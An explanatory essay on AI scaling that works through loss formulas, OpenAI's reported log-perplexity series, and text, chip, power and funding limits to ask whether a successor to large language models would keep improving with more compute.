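# Would scaling still work for other kinds of AI if large language models stopped improving?

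## What it means for scaling to saturate and for something else to take over

A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network, today nearly always a type called a transformer, that learns to predict the next piece of text from a vast body of writing and is then trained further on human feedback and on tasks. Over the past several years, developers have made these models more capable largely by scaling them, which means giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more text, and more compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The improvement has been regular enough for researchers to fit formulas to it, called scaling laws, which they use to predict how a model will perform before training it.

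People disagree about whether LLMs are nearing the limit of how much they can improve with more compute and data. If they reached that limit, would scaling still make some other kind of AI more capable?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks so. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) he answers people who say that LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do the intellectual work people do), that AGI needs a "new paradigm", and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. He lets the first two steps stand for the sake of argument and attacks the "therefore". On his reading of history, new paradigms let scaling continue after an old one had stopped converting scale into results efficiently. If LLMs hit a wall, he expects a few months of confusion while the big laboratories try out proposals they already have lying around.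 After that, the likeliest outcome in his view is that the new approach starts where LLMs stopped and improves at the same rate. (He also has an argument about how soon this would happen, which matters mainly for forecasts.)

For another kind of AI to take over, it has to become more capable with more compute, start near the level LLMs reached, and improve from there at the pace LLMs did before they stalled. Any of these conditions could fail while the others hold.

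The opposing view is that if LLMs stall, scaling itself is finished. It is mostly a mood or a slogan. *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes a "new dominant narrative" that model scaling is dead, and calls it premature. Alexander's companion post on Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, responds to the claim that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start fast and flatten out. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, starts from the physical reality of computation, and a physical limit would constrain a successor as much as an LLM.

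Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, takes a different position. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a reply to an earlier Alexander essay, he answers "probably so", which puts him closer to Alexander on the need for a successor than their quarrel suggests. His sharper objection is to the word "scaling". *A New AI Scaling Law Shell Game* argues that the word used to mean that one could predict a model's performance from its data and compute, and now means only that things will get better somehow if developers keep adjusting something. This objection has some force against Alexander. Nobody can fit a curve for a paradigm that hasn't been chosen yet, so for now "scaling will continue" can be claimed only in the second, weaker sense.

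### The loss formula

Scaling laws describe a quantity called loss. Given some text, an LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text, so better prediction means lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with this formula:

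L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other values come from the fit. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. The term a/N^α is the penalty for using a finite network, even a perfectly trained one, and b/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The constants a and b set the sizes of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast each one shrinks as N and D grow.

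For forecasting, people usually want loss as a function of compute alone. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and for any budget C there is a best way to divide it between a bigger network and more text. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, gives the derivation. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With these values in the formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate, so they merge:

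L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

A is the coefficient, a constant that absorbs a, b and the exponents. γ is the slope, or scaling exponent. The loss above the floor, L − E, is the reducible loss. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, it is a straight line. γ sets the line's steepness and A sets its height.

Halving the reducible loss requires a new compute budget C′ with (C′/C)^γ = 2, which gives C′ = 2^(1/γ)·C. If γ is 1/6, that is 64 times the original compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 64 (4,096 times the original in all) and removes only half as much loss as the first halving.

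The value of γ depends on the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected exponents imply a γ of about 0.18. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had found an exponent of 0.050.

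| Fit | γ | What halves | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | total loss | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded values | 0.155 | reducible loss | about 88 times |
| Round figure | 1/6 | reducible loss | 64 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | reducible loss | about 49 times |

The top row is the famous one. Toby Ord leans on it in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), where he points out that bringing the loss down from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute. But it isn't comparable with the others. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a bare power law with no floor, so their exponent covers the total loss, including whatever part no amount of compute can remove. (They did note that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.)

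Total loss can appear to level off even when a scaling law holds exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula puts its loss at about 1.97, of which 1.82 is floor and only 0.16 is reducible. Forty-nine times the compute would halve the reducible part, but total loss would fall only to 1.90, so a chart of it would look nearly flat. Ord also notes that the Chinchilla curve bends on logarithmic axes, and concludes that returns are worse than a power law. A floor by itself would produce such a bend, but it would not explain the curvature that Hoffmann and colleagues also saw in how the best model size grows with compute, which they left for later work.

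Nobody observes the floor directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates it to 0.593 bits per byte for one set of texts. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638, so if the extrapolation is right, about 7% of that loss is still reducible. The paper also reruns its analysis with the floor set at 0.638, which suggests that the floor is known only roughly.

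### When a slowdown counts as saturation

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know ten times as much after reading a hundred more, and that LLMs face the same problem with data. He cited a Bloomberg report that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had fallen short of expectations. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured this in detail and were designing their models around it. Diminishing returns would therefore be news only if they were worse than the power law already predicts. Gwern's *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* says this is what people really mean by the phrase, defining it as "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws".

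Gwern seems right that returns diminish even when a scaling law holds, which rebuts much of the case that LLMs have hit a wall. Scaling saturates when gains fall below what the established law predicts, or when developers can no longer increase one of the inputs. Whether LLMs have met either condition is contested.

Gwern's comment also lists several reasons a model might disappoint. Training might have broken down. The model might have trained normally and still predicted text worse than the scaling law implies, which is the only one of these explanations that counts against the law itself. The developer might have lacked the data centres to attempt a real scale-up, in which case an input has run short and the law is untested. Or the model might predict text as well as expected while its benchmark scores don't improve.

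The last case is awkward because the formula describes loss, while people care about ability. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises a paper by Sara Hooker, which argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pre-training (the initial text-prediction stage), not performance on tasks. Projections of task performance have been both too high and too low. The Georgetown policy institute CSET once estimated that raising a code-writing model's compute budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift its pass rate from about 65% to 75%, and that even a trillion-dollar version would reach only 90%. The record had already passed those figures because users had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

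Spotting a shortfall also requires a reliable prediction to compare against. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the Chinchilla formula's fitted constants barely change under three different ways of counting parameters. *Skaling* (2026) is less reassuring. It compares how well the Chinchilla formula and a proposed rival extrapolate. On one full grid of training runs, the two did about equally well at the far end, but on a sparser set the rival's error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. A modest shortfall at the frontier could therefore be the result of using the wrong formula.

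### A lower curve or a steeper one

A successor is an approach that takes over from LLMs as the main route to more capable general AI. It restarts growth if improvement then returns to at least its earlier pace. In the formula, a successor can outperform LLMs through a lower coefficient A or a larger slope γ.

If γ is 1/6, a new method with the same slope as the old one and half the coefficient A matches the old method's loss with 1/64 of the compute at every scale. This compute multiplier of 64 is an enormous gain, but it comes only once. Halving the loss again still takes 64 times as much compute, because A cancels out of the calculation.

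Now suppose a different method has a slope of 1/5, so each halving takes 32 times the compute instead of 64. Below the crossover, the compute budget at which the two curves meet, this method is worse than the one it replaces. Above the crossover it is better, and its advantage grows slowly. At a thousand times the crossover, it matches what the old method would achieve with about four times as much compute, and at a million times, with about sixteen times as much. It would need to go roughly a billion times past the crossover to match the one-off gain in the previous example. A steeper slope is therefore more valuable in the long run, but it can take an enormous increase in compute for the advantage to become large.

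Ord thinks recent algorithmic progress has only lowered the constant. He cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so effective compute grew roughly twelvefold a year. With γ at 1/6, that growth would shrink the reducible loss by about a third each year, compared with about 17% from better algorithms alone. Lu's paper depends on the same point, that one-off efficiency gains can sustain progress on an unchanged slope if they keep coming.

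Alexander's "same rate" could therefore mean the same slope or the same pace of progress. A successor with the LLM slope would keep the old pace if compute and efficiency kept growing as before. If either slowed, it would need a steeper slope to compensate. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods with larger exponents, and Ord thinks someone may find an architecture with much stronger returns to scale, since the human mind learns without an internet's worth of data. The brain is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a low coefficient would also explain how a learner reaches a high level from little data, and a slope can't be estimated from a single point.

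### How different a successor has to be

Alexander sorts paradigms by ancestry, asking how recent a common ancestor AGI and today's chatbots will share. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, modern deep learning to about 2010, and the transformer to 2017. For questions about scaling, it is more useful to ask what a new approach changes in the formula. There are roughly three degrees of change.

The smallest change is a new architecture trained on the same text to do the same task. Kaplan and colleagues trained some LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to make this comparison. The entropy of the text doesn't depend on the network, so the true floor stays the same, although A and γ can change. A shortage of text would also limit the new architecture.

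A larger change gives the system a new objective or a new kind of data, such as video, and this changes the floor as well. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted the same form, a floor plus a power law, in several domains including images and video, and each domain had its own floor. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) uses the form for image compression. Its recurrence is mildly encouraging for Alexander, but lowering the loss on video is a different achievement from lowering it on text, and the formula provides no way to convert one into the other.

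The largest change is a new source of learning signal, especially an agent's own experience, where it acts, sees what happens and learns from the result. The agent then uses compute to produce D, which previously consisted of material that people wrote. The improvement is in success at tasks, so even L has to be redefined.

Some systems fall near the boundaries between these categories. Looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times, belong with the new architectures. They use each parameter several times per token, so C ≈ 6ND no longer holds and any comparison has to count compute directly. Kaplan and colleagues included an early version, the Universal Transformer, in their comparisons. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token, change the objective but use the same kind of data. They scale much like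 ordinary LLMs. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula and gets similar exponents, though making the best use of a given amount of compute takes 2.2 to 6.7 times more data.

The hardest case to classify is the LLM that goes through heavy reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and a checker rewards the correct answers. In the comments on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, one reader argued that current systems are no longer LLMs at all. Another, responding to a different worry that systems trained by imitation can never learn continually, pointed out that LLMs have for some time been learning in other ways too. Although these systems learn partly from experience, it makes sense to keep calling them LLMs, because they start from text prediction, keep the same network, and are what almost everyone has in mind when discussing whether LLMs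 are stalling. This does mean that some of what a successor might have offered already counts as LLM progress. A system that kept updating its own parameters from its work after release would be a clearer break, even with a transformer inside, because developers now freeze those parameters before anyone uses the model.

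## Where LLM scaling is running short, and which shortages a successor would share

In late 2026 the public evidence did not show LLMs stalling. Outsiders had long been guessing at the loss of the largest commercial models, a measure of how badly they predict text, because developers kept it secret. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. These figures let outsiders check whether text prediction is still improving. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits tied to this measure, and not to cross them until people can monitor AI behaviour better.

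### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss, calculated with natural logarithms. OpenAI computes it on parts of its own codebase that it holds back from training. A value of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (using the geometric mean), and 0.76 means about 47%.

Pachocki's text gives only some of the values. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, adds figures for several other OpenAI models, including o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Microsoft ran OpenAI's test on its own MAI-2 model, with OpenAI's permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in his newsletter, thezvi.

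| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

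Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and a renewed fall from GPT-5.3 onwards. Cotra and Denain (2026) measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The slower rate averages two quite different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, about two years later.

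OpenAI seems to have added little compute to pretraining during that flat stretch, so it would look like saturation on a chart plotted by date even if the scaling law, which relates loss to compute, still held. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, until GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the flat stretch didn't test the scaling law. GPT-4.5, the period's big pretrained model, did reach a lower loss than other models released around the same time.

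Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the whole series as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, but he would still like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would settle whether pretraining has plateaued, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

### Whether the measurements are sound

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used a newer one. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 did would then score 0.958 instead of 0.91, because the same total is divided by fewer tokens. That difference of 0.048 is much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so an uncorrected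 switch could hide progress during the flat years. It could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, and Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants it is possible. Microsoft's MAI-2 provides some evidence against Ord's view. It uses OpenAI's tokenizer and comes close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. A spurious drop could occur if OpenAI's test code had leaked into its training data, but then another company's model should not have dropped too.

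Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. (Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, is the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.) Anthropic's loss also falls over time, and another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes a sharp drop for an unreleased model from November 2026. Because loss falls at both companies, OpenAI's curve is less likely to be a fluke of its test set, although the absolute values can't be compared across labs.

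The choice of test data is a more serious problem, because OpenAI measures how well models predict code. Pachocki concedes in a footnote that this is a poor proxy for the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Recent models could have a milder version of the same problem, since adding more code to the training mix should lower a model's loss on code but might not make it better at anything else. This could explain some of the drop in loss in 2026, and a second test set of ordinary prose would show how much.

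### Why the loss began falling faster

If the acceleration is real, gw proposes a mundane explanation: OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then spent compute it had been unable to use. The timing fits, since the acceleration comes at about the same time as a model OpenAI called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* likewise reports Brockman saying that GPT-5.5 capped a two-year research effort.

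Pachocki gives a similar account. He attributes the steep part of the curve mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI systems helping with the work, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He also thinks it is conceivable that AI will discover many improvements to pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027.

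Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If OpenAI was catching up, the rate since February 2026 is temporary, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. That average is roughly 0.06 a year (from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years), well above the slow line and well below the fast one. If automated research is the cause, the fast rate could continue or increase. The choice between them matters little for the question of saturation, because the old method was still improving at the end of 2026 under either explanation.

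### The capability index

Loss covers only pretraining, so it also helps to measure finished models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026, Epoch scored the frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. It estimated that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

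People disagree about whether the index has sped up, but hardly anyone claims that it has flattened. After an alarming METR result for Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, Marcus pointed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to a graph by the writer Ramez Naam on which Mythos was not far off the ECI trend. He also credits much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and verification systems instead of larger models, and doesn't see it as proof that LLMs can scale forever. He is right that the index can't separate these causes. It can rise even when the base model has stopped improving, as probably happened during OpenAI's flat years.

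METR later investigated Anthropic using the company's internal data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam and METR may both be right, since they looked at different models. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress has been steady apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

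In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. With so few models, and with much of METR's report redacted, there isn't enough data to distinguish firmly between this pattern and a smooth doubling.

Sara Hooker's objection, in her paper on the slow death of scaling, applies to the index too. If scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, an index that keeps rising doesn't confirm them. A disclosure from Anthropic gives her some support. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to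 stay on the old trend, so at least one leading company advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute that the trend implied.

A larger training run should still do better than a smaller one that uses the same methods, even if Hooker could fairly say that raw compute was not the main driver. Better methods lower the coefficient A, so the same compute produces a better result. The disclosure also suggests that Anthropic had room to scale up when it trained these models, so the inputs had not run out, although each of them has a limit.

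### The floor of text prediction

Pachocki says nobody knows how high the floor is for OpenAI's code. This matters because a scaling law applies only to the reducible loss, the part above the floor. The table below uses a slope rounded to 1/6 to show how many times more effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) two different reductions in loss would require. The slope comes from ordinary text and may differ for code.

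| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times | 7 times |
| 0.6 | 53 times | 32 times |

OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to the model that solved mathematics problems could therefore equal a 3-fold or a 50-fold increase in effective compute. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that progress beat the scaling law or fell short of it without knowing the floor and the compute budgets. Reaching the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities might take 2 or 30 times as much effective compute. If the floor is above 0.7, no predictor will ever reach that point.

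Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, progress in log-perplexity will slow, but smaller gains will bring larger increases in intelligence. This is plausible because most tokens in a program are easy to guess from the ones before them, so a strong model's remaining avoidable errors should be concentrated where a correct guess requires understanding what the program does. But a slowdown in log-perplexity would then look the same whether the model was nearing the floor and becoming much more intelligent or had stopped improving, so distinguishing the two requires testing what the model can do.

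This floor applies only to systems that learn to predict the same text. That would include a new architecture trained on that text, but not a video model or an agent that learns from its own attempts at tasks. The agent's success rate can't exceed 100%, but its developers can give it harder tasks.

The floor also limits prediction more than it limits ability. OpenAI notes that reasoning step by step before answering doesn't reduce perplexity, although it makes models drastically more capable. An LLM whose base model had reached the floor could keep improving through further training on tasks, giving it a second scaling curve.

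### The supply of human text

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing network size and training text at about the same rate, so the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If developers scaled up from Chinchilla by that rule, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^27 about 58 trillion.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for how often a model can usefully train on the same text. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Under the Chinchilla rule, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, hundreds of times larger than most of Anthropic's runs in 2026. The low and high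 estimates would be enough for runs of about 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

This doesn't mean that text is plentiful. Developers often train a smaller network on much more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller network is cheaper to run for customers, and this uses up the stock sooner. Text on particular subjects can also run out long before text in general. Still, if the estimate is anywhere near right, it is hard to blame a global shortage of words for any slowdown in runs below 10^26 FLOP. (There is also a theory that the number of training steps limits pretraining, with the supply of data playing a smaller part. If it is correct, more text would help less than the formula implies.)

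How much of this shortage a successor would share depends on what it learns from:

- A new architecture trained on text would draw on the same 300 trillion tokens. It could get further with them if it learned more from each one, which in the loss formula means a smaller b or a larger β.
- A video model would have a separate supply. Whether video teaches the things that text has taught LLMs is another matter, and a large stock of data is no use if the answer is no.
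- An agent that learns from experience can produce new data for as long as it can act. It pays for that data in compute, or in real time if it operates a physical robot, so some of the data shortage turns into a compute shortage.

### Chips, power and money

The hardware limit was already visible in 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) at the start of that year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, occupying around half of the company's chips for three months. Josh You thought this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. By one estimate, serving users took 44% of its compute.

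Transformer also gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The H100, the standard chip by 2025, is about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would need about 800,000 H100s for the same period. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to expand its capacity tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, but would still require roughly a fivefold increase each year.

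Those 800,000 chips would also need about 1.1 gigawatts of electricity, comparable to the output of a large nuclear reactor. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI judged that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. Such a run would use 2,000 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run and, at a slope of 1/6, would cut the reducible loss by about 70% even if methods didn't improve.

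By the central estimates, LLMs would run out of text at about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and developers would reach the power and chip limit at about 2 × 10^29. A successor that needed no human text would escape the first limit but could use only about seven times as much compute before reaching the second. At a slope of 1/6, that would cut its reducible loss by 28%. Both estimates are rough and date from 2024, and at the high end of the text estimate the power limit comes first. Even so, escaping the text limit looks like a fairly modest advantage unless the successor also makes better use of compute. A model that learned from video instead of text, for example, would still need the same data centres and electricity.

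Scarce hardware also slows a successor before anyone reaches an absolute limit. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, the slope is 1/6, and methods do not improve. The reducible loss then shrinks by about 21% a year. If compute grows only twofold a year, the reducible loss shrinks by about 11% for an LLM or any other approach with that slope. A successor would need a slope of 1/3 to get back to 21%.

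Money is different, because its supply depends on what investors expect. Sevilla and colleagues' projection assumes that companies will be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. They might be, as long as each generation of models earns more than the last. If LLMs stalled, the revenue meant to fund the next generation might not arrive, and a successor could face a tighter budget than LLMs ever did. But a stall might also leave behind data centres full of chips that nobody needed for larger LLMs. A promising new method could use them cheaply, though it would have to attract its own funding to scale further.

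### Lower loss and useful ability

The last possible limit is that models stop becoming more useful even though loss keeps falling. Kaplan's figures are the best evidence on this. IT之家 reports that he compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. o3 scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 hardly differ in loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes these gains, which came with almost no change in loss, to reinforcement learning.

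GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than o3's, yet it scores only 137. This comparison mixes two kinds of training, because o3 had been trained extensively in reasoning and GPT-4.5 hadn't. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it hadn't had that training either. GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, so the better base model did help, although less than reasoning training did, and the improvement took a much larger run.

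This largely explains why GPT-4.5 disappointed people. Transformer quotes You's view that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. In 2025, reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve models than more pretraining. OpenAI's choice of the cheaper method doesn't show that pretraining had stopped yielding gains, and the company later went back to it.

Pachocki argues that a model's abilities are closely linked to its loss. By his account, models gained the ability to reason productively in steps at GPT-4's loss, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. When OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to answer open mathematical questions that the company had been posing to its models for more than a year. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doesn't infer that the lower loss was responsible,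 since many things about the models improve at the same time and any of them might be the cause. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

Mowshowitz's caution seems justified, though the 2026 record is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that lower loss no longer makes models more capable. Kaplan opposes using loss alone as a safety limit, but he still calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

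The link between loss and ability would probably be even less clear for a successor. Researchers have spent years learning roughly what a given loss on text means for a finished LLM. Nobody has a comparable record for video, so a video model's loss could fall predictably with scale for years before anyone knew whether the model was becoming more intelligent. Training an agent directly on tasks avoids part of the difficulty, because its developers measure success itself, but they still have to find out whether success on the training tasks carries over to others.

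### What a stall would and would not imply

If LLMs did stall, the effect on other approaches would depend on the cause. If LLMs had reached the limit of how well text can be predicted, a new architecture trained on the same text would stall too, but a robot learner would not be affected. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow every approach. Someone who concludes that "scaling is dead" because one curve has flattened is assuming that other approaches share the cause, without identifying what it is.

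Judging OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 by pretraining loss alone would have been a mistake. The loss would have shown almost no improvement, while the capability index rose by 22 points. One input had stopped growing, and the gains were coming from another kind of training.

A flat loss curve is also no evidence that another approach will scale, though it gives people a reason to look for one. Reinforcement learning worked because it suited the tasks and because developers had a strong base model to apply it to. If it had failed, the loss curve of those years would have looked the same. Evidence that a successor scales has to come from measurements of that successor.

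| Limit | Evidence in late 2026 | Would a successor inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of text prediction | Exists, but its height is unknown; OpenAI's loss was still falling | Yes, if it predicts the same text; otherwise it has a floor or ceiling of its own |
| Human text | Roughly 300 trillion usable tokens by a 2024 estimate, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP | Yes for a new text architecture, though it might learn more per token; no for video or an agent's own experience |
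| Chips | Held back larger runs in 2025; most 2026 Claude models used under 10^26 FLOP | Yes, unless it needs far less compute or different hardware |
| Power | Together with chips, caps runs at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, by a 2024 estimate | Yes, including a video learner |
| Money | Depends on investors expecting further progress | Partly: it could use existing data centres but would have to attract new funding |
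| Weak link between loss and ability | Reinforcement learning raised ability at constant loss; better base models still helped | Yes, and probably worse for video; less so for an agent trained directly on tasks |

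## Why loss falls as a power law, and what that implies for a new architecture

Until a successor to LLMs exists, the best way to estimate its slope is to understand why LLMs have theirs. Researchers have attributed the LLM slope to the text that LLMs learn from, to general features of how the networks work, and to how well a network suits its task. If the cause is the text, a new architecture trained on the same text probably can't change the slope much, but it might if the cause is the network.

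### The data as the cause

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a power law from geometry. Imagine a smooth function of d variables, each running from 0 to 1. A model approximates it by cutting the space of inputs into cubes of side s and fitting a linear piece inside each cube. That takes N = s^(−d) cubes, and about as many parameters. A linear piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows with the square of the miss, so it is proportional to s⁴. Replacing s with N^(−1/d) gives:

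reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the side of every cube divides the loss by 16 but requires 2^d times as many parameters. The parameter slope α is therefore about 4/d, so loss falls slowly as parameters are added when d is large.

A computer stores a photograph or a page of text as thousands of numbers, but these numbers don't vary independently. The d in the formula is the number of independent kinds of variation that matter for the task, called the data's intrinsic dimension. The data lie on a d-dimensional surface called the data manifold.

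The formula worked well on data that Sharma and Kaplan generated from random networks with a known number of input variables, but less well on language. The parameter slope for GPT-type models was 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90 from the distances between neighbouring points inside the networks. They point out that 4/d is strictly a minimum for the slope, and that a transformer may mix several manifolds together, which would make the measured dimension too high. However, the 0.076 comes from Kaplan and colleagues' fit, which had no loss floor. The corrected Chinchilla fit has one and gives a slope of about 0.35, which implies a dimension of only 11, so the mismatch is larger than it looked in 2020.

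*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the power law through skills instead of geometry. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. It also assumes that the kth most common skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that the network learns the most common skills first. Once the network has learned n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the rest, which falls as n^(−α).

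If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter slope is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn from D tokens then has a frequency proportional to 1/D. So n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the data slope β is α/(α+1).

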